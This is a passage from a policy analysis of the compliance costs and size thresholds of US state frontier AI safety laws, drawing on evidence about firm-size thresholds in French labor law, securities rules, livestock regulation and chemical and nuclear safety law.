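The price of an audit will depend on how deep it goes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend soon for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information so that they rely less on the company's word. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Four auditors working for three months at $300 an hour each would charge about $580,000. A review that only compared a published framework with internal records might cost a fraction of that.

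NetChoice adds that compliance burdens startups more than incumbents. That is likely true of audits in general, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois requirement does not apply to small developers. Some developers would pay for such reviews anyway. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to them before any law required them.

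None of these estimates includes security, which could be the largest cost. Ten security specialists on the highest salary in The Future Society's calculation would cost €4.2 million a year, three times its total for a 10^26 model. The state laws require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights but do not say how strong the protection must be. The laws therefore impose only the cost of writing the explanation, and a lab that hires the ten specialists does so by choice. A law that set a security standard would raise compliance costs more than any other new duty.

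### The total for one lab

The next table combines the figures for a lab that trains one model with 10^26 operations in a year.

| Duty | Rough yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report and incident reporting | $70,000 | 333 hours at $200 |
| Safety framework and related paperwork | $210,000 to $560,000 | Chatbots' estimates for the RAISE Act |
| Internal and external evaluations | $1.1 million | The Future Society |
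| Annual audit | $580,000 | Four auditors for three months |
| Security | Unknown | No legal standard |

Excluding security costs, the total is between $2 million and $2.4 million. This is probably too high, because the chatbots' hours overlap with other rows. A lab in the lower tier of the state laws has to pay only the costs in the first row.

The full total is less than 2 percent of the cost of the $140 million training run. For any developer that met New York's original test of $100 million in computing costs (DLA Piper, 2025), the share would have been at most about 2.4 percent. The costs are an even smaller share of the money raised by the best-known pre-revenue labs. AMI Labs could pay for a year of full duties with about 0.2 percent of what it has raised, and Safe Superintelligence with 0.03 percent.

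These duties would ruin a startup with $5 million, but such a startup cannot afford to train a model above the compute threshold, and won't be able to for years if the threshold stays at 10^26 operations. If legislators lowered the threshold to cover a dangerous model that cost $300,000 to train, complying with all the duties would cost about seven times as much as training it. Cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt small firms from today's rules, but it would be a much stronger one if the rules covered models that are cheap to train.

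### Staff time and delay

Money is the easiest of these burdens for a well-funded lab to bear. The Future Society's five testers would need more than five months to test a model trained with 10^26 operations, or about 27 months of one person's time. The chatbots' upper estimate for paperwork adds about 17 months. Testing and paperwork together would take 7 percent of a year's staff time at a lab with 50 employees, and less than 0.1 percent at a company with 5,000. The small lab would also have to divert some of its scarcest people, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes research skill.

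A small developer could hire outsiders instead of using its own staff, but at a higher price. California's official estimate for a privacy rule assumed $56.40 an hour for in-house work, while Rinehart found cybersecurity consultants charging about $148 an hour.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of this work, including running evaluations, compiling transparency reports and watching for incidents. That would shrink the advantage of large firms with compliance departments. They suggest that legislators could write a rule that takes effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work. Frontier developers should be among the first to benefit, since they have their own powerful models. But a lab that used a new model to write that model's safety report would need someone else to check the result.

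Delay can cost more than either. The R Street Institute's 2025 coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, argued that fixed checks before release suit AI badly because developers improve models through rapid testing and refinement. If a startup with $100 million in annual sales depended entirely on its next model and had to delay the release by five months, it would lose about $42 million in sales, roughly 20 times the cost of all the duties in the table.

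The amended New York law avoids most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it deploys the model. No official has to approve the report first, and a lab can start testing before training ends.

### Compliance costs by firm size

Evidence from the wider economy gives only partial support to the belief that regulation costs small firms more. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured how much of each firm's payroll goes to regulatory work. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with federal pay data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. In simplified form:

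Compliance share = sum over occupations of (regulatory part of the job × wages paid for it) ÷ total wages

A firm with a $10 million payroll might pay $500,000 to compliance officers, whose work is 80 percent regulatory, and $1 million to engineers, whose work is 5 percent regulatory. Regulatory work would then account for $450,000, or 4.5 percent of its payroll. The average firm's share was between 1.34 and 3.33 percent, depending on how broadly the researchers defined regulatory work.

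Mid-sized firms bore the heaviest burden. In the version that Trebbi and Zhang published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, firms with about 500 employees had a compliance share 47 percent above that of the smallest firms and 18 percent above that of the largest. The decline among larger firms fits the theory of fixed costs, and Trebbi and colleagues found that big companies save money by giving compliance work to specialists. The low share among the smallest firms comes at least partly from existing exemptions, so it does not show that uniform rules would cost them little. The data also leave out the one-time cost of learning a new rule and payments to outside lawyers and consultants, which may matter more to a startup than to an established firm.

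An older estimate points the other way. Nicole and Mark Crain, in a 2010 study for the US Small Business Administration, put the cost of federal regulation at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 workers and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. Politicians widely quoted the study and its total of $1.75 trillion a year. About 70 percent of that total came from comparing countries' incomes with a World Bank index of how people perceive the quality of regulation. The Congressional Research Service and other critics questioned whether such an index could measure costs. The gap between small and large firms came mainly from environmental and tax rules, for which the study used other methods, so this criticism does not refute it. But a gap that comes from pollution controls and tax returns is weak evidence about compliance costs for AI labs.

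### What Europe's data protection law did to competition

The best evidence that uniform rules can concentrate a market comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies largely the same duties to large and small firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining the most. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

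Venture investment also fell. In a 2018 working paper on the GDPR, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared technology startups in Europe with American ones before and after the law. European startups had about 18 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised about 40 percent less. The comparison covers only the first months under the law, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce it.

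These results apply only partly to frontier AI. Websites dropped small suppliers because the websites themselves could be fined for what a supplier did with personal data. A business that buys access to an AI model has no such reason to prefer a large developer, because New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, does not treat customers as frontier developers. The GDPR also covered tiny firms for which legal fees were a serious expense, whereas a frontier developer has already paid for an enormous training run.

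With only a dozen or so developers, the standard measure of concentration would also fail to capture much of the harm to competition. The index used for the web suppliers is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percent. If the index is 2,000 and a firm with 1 percent of the market closes, it rises only to about 2,040, assuming the firm's customers spread among the others in proportion to their size. If a pre-revenue lab closes, the index does not change, even if that lab would have become the leaders' strongest rival. The investment study is therefore more relevant than the web-supplier study. Investors have put billions of dollars into new labs since California enacted SB 53, which suggests that the state laws have not deterred them, but most of those labs have had at most light duties under those laws.

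### Whether large labs want the rules as a moat

A company that wanted regulation to keep rivals out would favor expensive duties for everyone, but the leading labs have mostly not taken that position in public. OpenAI praised SB 315, which exempts its smaller competitors from audits, as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would lower the compute threshold, but its revenue and spending thresholds would still exempt most startups.

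That proposal would probably cover Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI, which the state laws place in the lower tier at most. Anthropic would therefore gain somewhat at the expense of two possible rivals. But the full duties would cost each only about $2.4 million a year, too little to keep either out of the market.

Much of the industry has fought these laws. Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and technology trade groups lobbied against New York's bill while it awaited the governor's signature in 2025. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported the bill, said that a political fund of more than $100 million, financed by AI executives, had chosen the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Those executives would have had little reason to target him if they had seen the bill as protection from competition. Some labs may still see such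 rules that way, since executives and investors at different companies want different things.

Large companies can also comply with existing rules more easily. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Bores, the act's sponsors, argued that their bill was workable because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The signatures of those three companies show only that large companies can comply. The smaller signatories are better evidence, but many probably have no model powerful enough to trigger the code's safety commitments.

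A shortage of auditors could protect incumbents more than the cost of audits does. Brundage and colleagues say that the supply of qualified auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality. If a law required every frontier developer to pass an outside assessment before releasing a model, and only a few organizations could do the assessments, the largest labs could book those organizations months ahead. Even a well-funded startup might then have to wait while its rivals kept releasing models.

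## Whether companies hold back growth to stay under a size threshold

A company can avoid compliance costs by staying below the size at which the rules apply. Economists look for this by counting firms near the threshold. An unusual number just below it, called bunching, suggests that some firms are avoiding the rules. If those firms have actually held back their growth, the economy loses the extra output they would have produced. The public also loses any protection the rules would have provided.

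### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, economists estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. They either fit a smooth curve to firms well away from the threshold or use data from years when the rule did not apply. They then use the surplus of firms just below the threshold to estimate how far firms have held back and, from that, how much profit those firms gave up to avoid the rule.

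Suppose a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees. The smooth curve predicts 100 firms at each size around 50, but 400 firms have 49 employees and none have 50, 51 or 52.

Sizes missing above the threshold = surplus firms ÷ firms expected at each size = 300 ÷ 100 = 3

The surplus firms are therefore those that would have had 50, 51 or 52 employees. If each extra worker adds €4,000 a year in profit, a firm that stopped at 49 instead of 52 gave up €12,000. A firm that wanted 53 employees would have given up €16,000 by stopping at 49, and it chose to grow. So the rule must cost a firm of this size between €12,000 and €16,000 a year.

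Some US rules for private investment funds apply to advisers managing more than $150 million. *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) uses the clustering of advisers just below that threshold to estimate that compliance cost an average of $54,000 a year. That was within the range the regulator had predicted and far below most of the industry's estimates. This method does not rely on what companies say about their costs, which they have reason to exaggerate.

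However, the calculation works only if economists know what it costs a firm to stay below the threshold. If a firm can do so by misreporting its size, it gives up no profit, and economists can infer little about the cost of the rule from even a large surplus of firms just below the threshold.

### France's 50-employee threshold

French firms with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with their staff and send the government detailed monthly reports on employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these rules from tax records for 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers.

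In most countries, the number of firms falls with size in a regular way:

Number of firms with n employees ∝ n^(−β)

In France, β is about 1.8, so there should be roughly 4 percent fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. In one count of French manufacturers, 416 had 49 employees and only 160 had 50. The regular pattern resumes at about 59 employees, but with fewer firms at each size than the curve for smaller firms predicts. Garicano and colleagues infer from this shortfall that the rules make every worker more expensive, so that even firms well above the threshold hire fewer people.

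Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules are equivalent in cost to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. At 50 employees, the estimated cost of crossing the threshold is only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, or roughly €6,700, but it rises with each additional worker. The tax estimate depends on how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows, and it ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 percent under the different assumptions they tried.

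"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that rules for firms with 50 or more employees cost the French economy 3.4 percent of GDP, including about 140,000 jobs. The loss is that large because French wages do not fall enough to offset the cost of the rules. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP. Almost all of that 1.3 percent is the cost of complying, and only 0.02 percent of GDP is output lost because firms are the wrong size. The French evidence is therefore a stronger warning about expensive duties than about firms staying at 49 employees. The estimates also leave out some possible benefits of the rules, such as lower public health costs from fewer accidents at work.

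Lost innovation could be more serious, because it slows growth year after year. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms patenting dipped among those with just under 50 employees.

Firms near the threshold might have been different from the rest, so the researchers also looked at how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products rose. A 10 percent increase in a firm's market raised its patenting by about 1.1 percent on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, and the estimate for them was negative. The researchers estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, which lowers annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. They put the welfare loss at the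 equivalent of at least 2.2 percent of consumption.

The reduction in patenting was limited to incremental patents. A firm may skip a small improvement that it expects to take it from 48 employees to 51, while a firm that expects to reach 200 has much less reason to care about the threshold. Frontier AI labs are more like the second firm.

### Shrinking, misreporting and splitting

Much of the French surplus may come from firms under-reporting their workforce rather than limiting it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted each firm's workers from payroll records, where mistakes can lead to heavy fines, and the surplus at 49 employees disappeared. They also found that the share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave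 out one, and firms with 51 tended to leave out two.

A firm may benefit from under-reporting its workforce on its tax form, even though that figure does not legally determine its labor duties. The legal headcount is hard to calculate and is not public, so unions and employees often have only the declared figure to go by. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared workforce passed 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) conclude in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that the threshold may have only limited effects on firms' growth.

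Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting but doubted that it explained much. They noted that France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and that hours and investment per worker rise just below the threshold, as expected if firms avoid hiring. But a firm that employed 52 people and declared 49 could also appear to have more investment per worker, because researchers would divide its investment by too few workers. A better defense is that their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms well above 50 employees, which they also find in payroll data. Aghion and colleagues draw mainly on the same tax records, so some of the firms they place just below the threshold may have been above it.

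An owner who wants 50 workers could also put 25 in each of two companies, but each company would need its own accounts and would have to operate separately. Garicano and colleagues found the same break at 50 employees among independent firms as among members of larger groups, so splitting cannot be the whole explanation. The break became less pronounced when they added up the employees in each group, which suggests that some owners restructure to avoid the rules.

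The remedy depends on how firms stay under the threshold. If they actually shrink, the threshold may be too low or the duties too expensive. If they misreport their size, the problem is enforcement, and estimates of lost growth are too high. If they split into smaller companies, the rule should count related companies together.

### American companies and hog farms

US securities law exempts listed companies from some disclosure and auditing rules if their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, is below a threshold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million that applied in different periods. Companies clustered just below each threshold while it was in force, but not in other years.

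To stay below these thresholds, the companies borrowed more and paid out more cash to shareholders, which lowered the value of their shares but left investment and operations about the same. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when regulators measured the float. Ewens and colleagues used the extra borrowing to estimate that the rules cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value.

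Even so, few companies seem to plan around the thresholds. Removing all estimated regulatory costs would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public only from 0.95 to 1.4 percent. By that estimate, the costs explain about 7 percent of the fall in stock market listings. Ewens told Columbia Business School that a company's goal is to grow, so it will eventually cross the threshold. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found only modest bunching at $75 million between 2003 and 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. Bunching alone is not enough to measure compliance costs, according to the paper, because nobody can observe what companies spend to keep their float down.

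Farmers have fewer financial tricks for staying under a size threshold. In 2003 the US government tightened its rules on manure from large livestock farms, including hog farms with more than 2,500 animals. Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, compared the agricultural censuses of 2002 and 2007. Before the change, the number of farms at each size varied smoothly around 2,500 animals. By 2007 the number dropped sharply at that threshold, and about 8 percent of the nearby farms that might have been covered by the rules had avoided them. In some states the share was as high as 23 percent.

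Few of these farmers had sold pigs. In their fuller study, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, Sneeringer and Key (2011) attribute the avoidance primarily to new farms that started just below the threshold. A regulator who watched only for existing farms that shrank would have missed most of the avoidance.

The effect on pollution is the most troubling result for supporters of size exemptions. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) linked records of Iowa hog farms to readings from water monitors downstream. After 2003, ammonia concentrations fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large farms, but pollution rose downstream of medium-sized farms, which were exempt. Medium-sized farms had also become more common relative to large ones, so the rules had little discernible effect on overall water quality.

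### What an AI developer could do

A fast-growing AI lab has little reason to turn customers away to stay below $500 million in revenue. If the full duties would cost it $2.4 million a year and it keeps 50 cents of every extra dollar in sales, giving up sales would save money only when its revenue would otherwise have been between $500 million and $504.8 million. A lab whose revenue triples every year has slightly less than a 1 in 100 chance of ever ending a year in that range. For a company growing 5 percent a year, the chance is about 1 in 5, so a mature business with a sideline in AI is more likely to limit its sales to stay under the threshold than a successful startup. A startup's investors would also probably object far more to slower growth than to a $2.4 million bill.

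A company can stay under a revenue threshold more cheaply by delaying sales than by losing them. A lab on course for $515 million in annual revenue could postpone $20 million of business from December to January and remain in California's lower tier for another year. If the lab's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, a month's delay costs about $170,000. But companies generally record revenue when they provide a service, not when they send the bill, so the lab would have to delay the work itself, for instance by launching a product later. Ewens and colleagues consider revenue much harder to manipulate than public float.

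A developer that kept a model internal would earn no sales revenue from it and would not have to publish California's transparency report. This would be expensive for a lab that depends on sales, but not for one like Safe Superintelligence. As with the hog farms, avoidance may come mainly from new labs that plan to operate this way from the start, and it would be hard to tell whether the law had influenced them.

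A company could also outsource training to a smaller firm, as Chilson warned. To keep its own revenue out of the count, it would have to give up control of that firm and rely on a contract, such as an exclusive license to sell the finished model. That is a large sacrifice when the model is the company's most valuable asset. The arrangement would better suit a cloud provider or a large customer, which may want access to a model without needing to run the lab.

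The compute threshold is much easier to avoid than the revenue threshold. A developer chooses the size of a training run in advance, can stop it at almost any point, and usually has the only complete record of it. Trimming a run also costs very little capability. In Ho and colleagues' formula, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just below 10^26 lowers the score by:

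0.168 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.016

Better algorithms add about 0.297 a year, so they would make up the loss in about 20 days. Halving a training run of 2 × 10^26 would erase nearly five months of that progress, which would matter much more to a lab competing for the lead.

A developer that had already trained a frontier model would still be covered if it kept a new training run under the compute threshold, but in California it would not need a transparency report for the new model. If the rules don't make clear whether the operations used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, a lab near it can also leave them out without lying. French employers had a similar opportunity because few outsiders could work out a firm's legal headcount.

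Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations. More efficient training could explain this, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold ten times lower, so the disclosure is not evidence that it held back to stay under the threshold. A cluster of models between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 would be more suspicious, but labs usually keep these figures secret.

Even with full disclosure, bunching would be hard to detect statistically. The French and securities studies used thousands of firms, but only about a dozen companies train frontier models. The method also does not work for brand-new rules, according to Columbia Business School's account of the securities study. The state AI laws are still new, so for the next few years the best evidence of avoidance would be a lab's internal documents or an employee's testimony.

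### Making thresholds harder to avoid

The standard remedy for companies splitting up to stay under a threshold is to count affiliates toward a developer's size, as the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act do, though this can burden a small startup because of who owns it. A legislature could also cover contractual arrangements by counting any company that pays for most of a training run or has exclusive rights to the result, but this would bring some ordinary customers under the law.

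Averaging revenue over several years reduces the benefit of delaying a sale from December to January. With a three-year average, delaying $20 million in sales lowers the figure by only about $7 million. But averages respond slowly to growth. A lab with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in successive years has an average of $433 million, still below a $500 million threshold. California's single-year test would put it in the upper tier a year earlier. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month total avoids some of this delay by using a much lower threshold.

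A better rule for fast-growing companies would place a developer in the upper tier after one year above the threshold but let it leave only after two or three years below. This would stop companies from timing their sales to move in and out of the tier. A lab whose business collapsed would keep duties it could barely afford, but its models would be no less dangerous and its security might be getting worse.

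Complicated size tests can be hard to verify. Before 2019, French firms had to calculate their full-time-equivalent workforce every month, and they became subject to the labor duties after exceeding the threshold in at least 12 months of the previous three years. This kept a temporary rise in staff from triggering the duties, but it made the legal headcount so hard for outsiders to check that many of them relied on the number firms declared.

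Grace periods give a company time to prepare. France allowed one year after a firm met its test, and some newly listed US companies can keep their exemptions for up to five years. A grace period makes crossing the threshold less daunting, but the company must still comply eventually, so it still has a reason to stay below. Long grace periods are also a poor fit for AI. California already gives a lab that passes $500 million in March until the following January. With another year of grace, the lab might train and replace several models before the full duties applied. A period of ninety days, which Illinois allows for audits and the July FRONTIER Act allows for safety frameworks, is easier to defend.

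Starting the duties at different revenue levels would make each increase in costs smaller. Suppose the framework costs a lab $560,000 a year, evaluations $1.1 million and an audit $580,000. The largest increase would then be $1.1 million, and a lab would gain by holding back only if it were about to pass a threshold by less than $2.2 million in sales. Imposing all three duties at one threshold would make holding back worthwhile across a range more than twice as wide. But with separate thresholds, officials would have to check three instead of one, and the order of the duties would matter. Starting audits at $2 billion, for example, would leave some powerful labs unaudited for longer, while starting evaluations at $50 million would burden smaller labs.

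None of these devices does much about a developer that stops a training run just below 10^26 operations. Phasing in duties by compute would help. If developers had to file a short declaration at 10^25 operations and met further duties at each higher step, a lab that trimmed its run would still have to disclose it. Officials could then check the declared operations against the chip rental company's bills. Such checks seem worth having, because the surplus of French firms reporting 49 employees disappeared in payroll records, which employers could not safely falsify.

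## How chemical, nuclear, drug, food and banking law treat small firms

In the United States, the main safety duties for chemicals, nuclear material and new medicines depend on what a firm handles or sells. Small firms may get lower fees, simpler paperwork or free advice, but they seldom get a lower safety standard. Food and banking laws, by contrast, relax some safety rules for small firms. The difference largely depends on how much damage one small firm can do, but there are exceptions. For example, several gaps in the rules left a Texas fertilizer dealer with almost no oversight until an explosion there killed 15 people.

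### Chemicals

Chemical safety laws use hazard-based thresholds. A site has duties if it holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance. In Europe, a family business and a multinational that each keep 12 metric tons of chlorine have the same duties.

In the US, the process safety management rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protect workers, and the overlapping Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects people nearby. EPA (1994) set the program's thresholds at 500 to 20,000 pounds for toxic substances and 10,000 pounds for flammable ones. For high explosives, the agency based the threshold on how much could produce a potentially lethal blast 100 meters away, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). That threshold was 5,000 pounds, but EPA took explosives off the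 list in 1998 to settle a legal challenge from the industry.

The European Union's Seveso III directive is named after an Italian town where an accident in 1976 exposed thousands of people to dioxin, a poison. The directive has two tiers, and the table compares the thresholds for chlorine.

| Rule | Chlorine on site | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety management | 1,500 pounds (0.7 metric tons) | Hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, compliance audits |
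| EPA Risk Management Program | 2,500 pounds (1.1 metric tons) | Worst-case release analysis, accident prevention, emergency response, a plan filed with EPA |
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 metric tons | Notice to the authorities, accident prevention policy |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 metric tons | The same, plus a detailed safety report |

Chlorine often comes in cylinders that hold 2,000 pounds. A private waterworks with one cylinder is above OSHA's threshold for chlorine but below EPA's. A second cylinder connected to the same system puts the waterworks above both, but it would need twelve cylinders to reach the lower tier of Europe's rules.

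Seveso III also adds up similar hazards, so a site can't escape by holding slightly less than the threshold of each substance:

Total = (quantity of A ÷ threshold for A) + (quantity of B ÷ threshold for B) + …

The directive divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and covers the site if the total reaches 1. The lower-tier thresholds are 10 metric tons for chlorine and 20 for bromine, so a site with 6 tons of chlorine and 10 tons of bromine scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and enters the lower tier. OSHA addresses splitting between tanks, which it treats as a single process if they are close enough to be involved in the same release.

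EPA's program gives some sites lighter duties, based mainly on risk. Program 1, the lightest level, covers processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public and that have had no accident with serious off-site effects in five years. Program 3 covers processes subject to OSHA's rules and those in certain industries, such as oil refining. All other processes fall into Program 2, which has a simplified prevention program. A small company gets the lightest duties only if its process qualifies for Program 1.

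Another advantage of hazard-based thresholds is that firms can avoid them by reducing the hazard. A company that cuts its chlorine from 11 metric tons to 9 to escape Seveso III has less chlorine to leak, whereas postponing sales to stay below $500 million in revenue does not reduce any hazard. But a site with smaller stocks may need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto roads and railways.

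The American duties may soon become lighter for everyone. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would cut back requirements the agency added in 2024, including those on analyzing safer technology. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that a final rule was likely by the end of the year.

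### The explosion in West, Texas

On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, a city of about 2,800 people. Roughly 20 minutes after the first emergency call, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. It wrecked a nursing home, an apartment complex and two schools. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, noted that 665 students and 86 staff would have been at risk if classes had been in session.

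West Fertilizer was a family-owned dealer that stored and blended fertilizer for local farmers. The explosion at its facility caused about $230 million in insurance-related losses, and its $1 million liability policy could cover less than half of one percent of them. The company was judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, and it filed for bankruptcy.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 also killed 15 people, so the West explosion does not show that small firms are more dangerous. But BP was large enough to set aside more than $1 billion to compensate victims. After the West explosion, the city sued two fertilizer manufacturers and a broker for failing to warn the dealer of the danger, and settled for nearly $10.5 million in 2018. The federal government provided more than $16 million in disaster assistance.

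Insurers can inspect their customers, but insurance did not make up for thin regulation at West Fertilizer. One insurer inspected the company every year. In 2009 its consultant found exposed wiring and no sign of a safety meeting since 2006, and the insurer declined to renew the policy. The company then found another insurer, whose lawyer told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that a $1 million policy did not call for much on-site inspection. The low coverage left victims short of money and gave the insurer little reason to inspect.

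Texas did not require liability insurance from a business storing tons of ammonium nitrate near schools, though it required amusement ride operators to carry $1.5 million in coverage. After the ammonium nitrate exploded, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board made a recommendation to the state's insurance department. The Board's *Status Change Summary* (2021) records that the Board closed the recommendation five years later as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received".

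The biggest regulatory gap, which was unrelated to the company's size, was that neither OSHA's process safety list nor EPA's list included ammonium nitrate. *Chemical Safety* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the chemical met OSHA's criteria for listing and that officials could not find out why their predecessors had left it off. EPA had chosen to list toxic and flammable substances, and ammonium nitrate is neither. It doesn't burn by itself, but it can intensify a fire or explode.

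The next table shows which rules would have applied to the 40 to 60 US tons in West Fertilizer's building. Adding the other 100 tons, which were in a railcar, would not change the answers.

| Rule in 2013–14 | Ammonium nitrate threshold, in US tons | Did the building hold enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA storage standard from 1971 | 0.5 | Yes |
| US security reporting | 1 | Yes, but the company had not reported |
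| OSHA process safety and EPA risk management | None, because neither listed it | No |
| Canada: risk assessment and emergency plan | 22 | Yes |
| United Kingdom: notice to fire authorities | 28 | Yes |
| France: notice to local authorities | 276 | No |
| Seveso III, lower tier, for standard fertilizer | 1,378 | No |

A hazard-based threshold can fail by being too high as well as by omitting a substance. Europe's general threshold was more than 20 times the amount in West's building. Europe also has a much lower threshold, about 11 tons, for fertilizer that fails quality and detonation tests, so a similar European site might have been covered if its stock had failed them.

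West Fertilizer also held 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, more than three times the quantity that triggers OSHA's process safety rules. But OSHA exempted retailers because it assumed they sold hazardous chemicals in small packages. It later interpreted "retailer" to include any site that earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users, which made the exemption depend on income rather than hazard. The company sold mainly to farmers, so it was exempt however much ammonia it stored. If the rules had applied, the company would have had to study the layout of its site, and might have noticed the danger of keeping ammonia tanks near ammonium nitrate.

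The 1971 storage standard did apply, but it allowed wooden bins with a protective coating, and many in the fertilizer industry didn't know they had to follow it. OSHA had last visited the site in 1985, when it fined the company $30. GAO found that OSHA and state agencies had about 2,200 inspectors for 8 million employers in 2012 and inspected about 1 percent of those employers that year.

After regulators cited West Fertilizer over its ammonia in 2004 and 2006, it filed a new risk plan, obtained a missing permit and set up an inspection program. It had resisted some of its insurer's advice, which suggests that legal duties can change a small firm's behavior when advice doesn't. But its 2011 risk plan did not mention fire or explosion, so even a firm that follows the rules may overlook a danger the rules don't specify.

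OSHA narrowed the retail exemption in 2015. The fertilizer industry said the change would have covered more than 3,800 sites that stored ammonia. Dealers complained that the rule addressed ammonia when ammonium nitrate had caused the disaster, Government Technology reported. A federal appeals court struck down the change in 2016 because OSHA had made it without the required public comment. In 2018, Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, warned that a farm bill in Congress would permanently exempt some agricultural retailers. EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to its list when it revised the program in 2024.

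### Nuclear material and new drugs

A small company needs a license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or from a state acting under an agreement with it, to handle dangerous amounts of radioactive material. Security rules depend on the type and amount. For material that someone could use in a nuclear weapon, the commission adds up the quantities in grams:

Formula grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

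This formula counts uranium-235 only if it is in highly enriched uranium. Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams because a weapon needs less plutonium than uranium. The strictest protections apply from 5,000 formula grams, so they cover a site with 3,000 grams of uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium, which total 5,500 formula grams.

A company that checks pipe welds with an iridium-192 source above about 22 curies (a measure of radioactivity) must secure the source and vet anyone with unescorted access to it, even if the company has only five employees. Small companies can, however, pay a lower annual fee. In recent years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has capped the fee at roughly $5,000 for small entities and $1,000 for the smallest, while the full fee for some licenses is tens of thousands of dollars.

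New reactor companies have received similar help. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly charge for reviewing advanced reactor designs by more than half, but a startup must still show that its reactor would adequately protect the public. Insurance requirements also depend on the hazard. Each large power reactor must have $500 million in primary liability coverage, backed by an industry pool of roughly $16 billion. For many smaller reactors, the required amount depends on the reactor's power and the nearby population.

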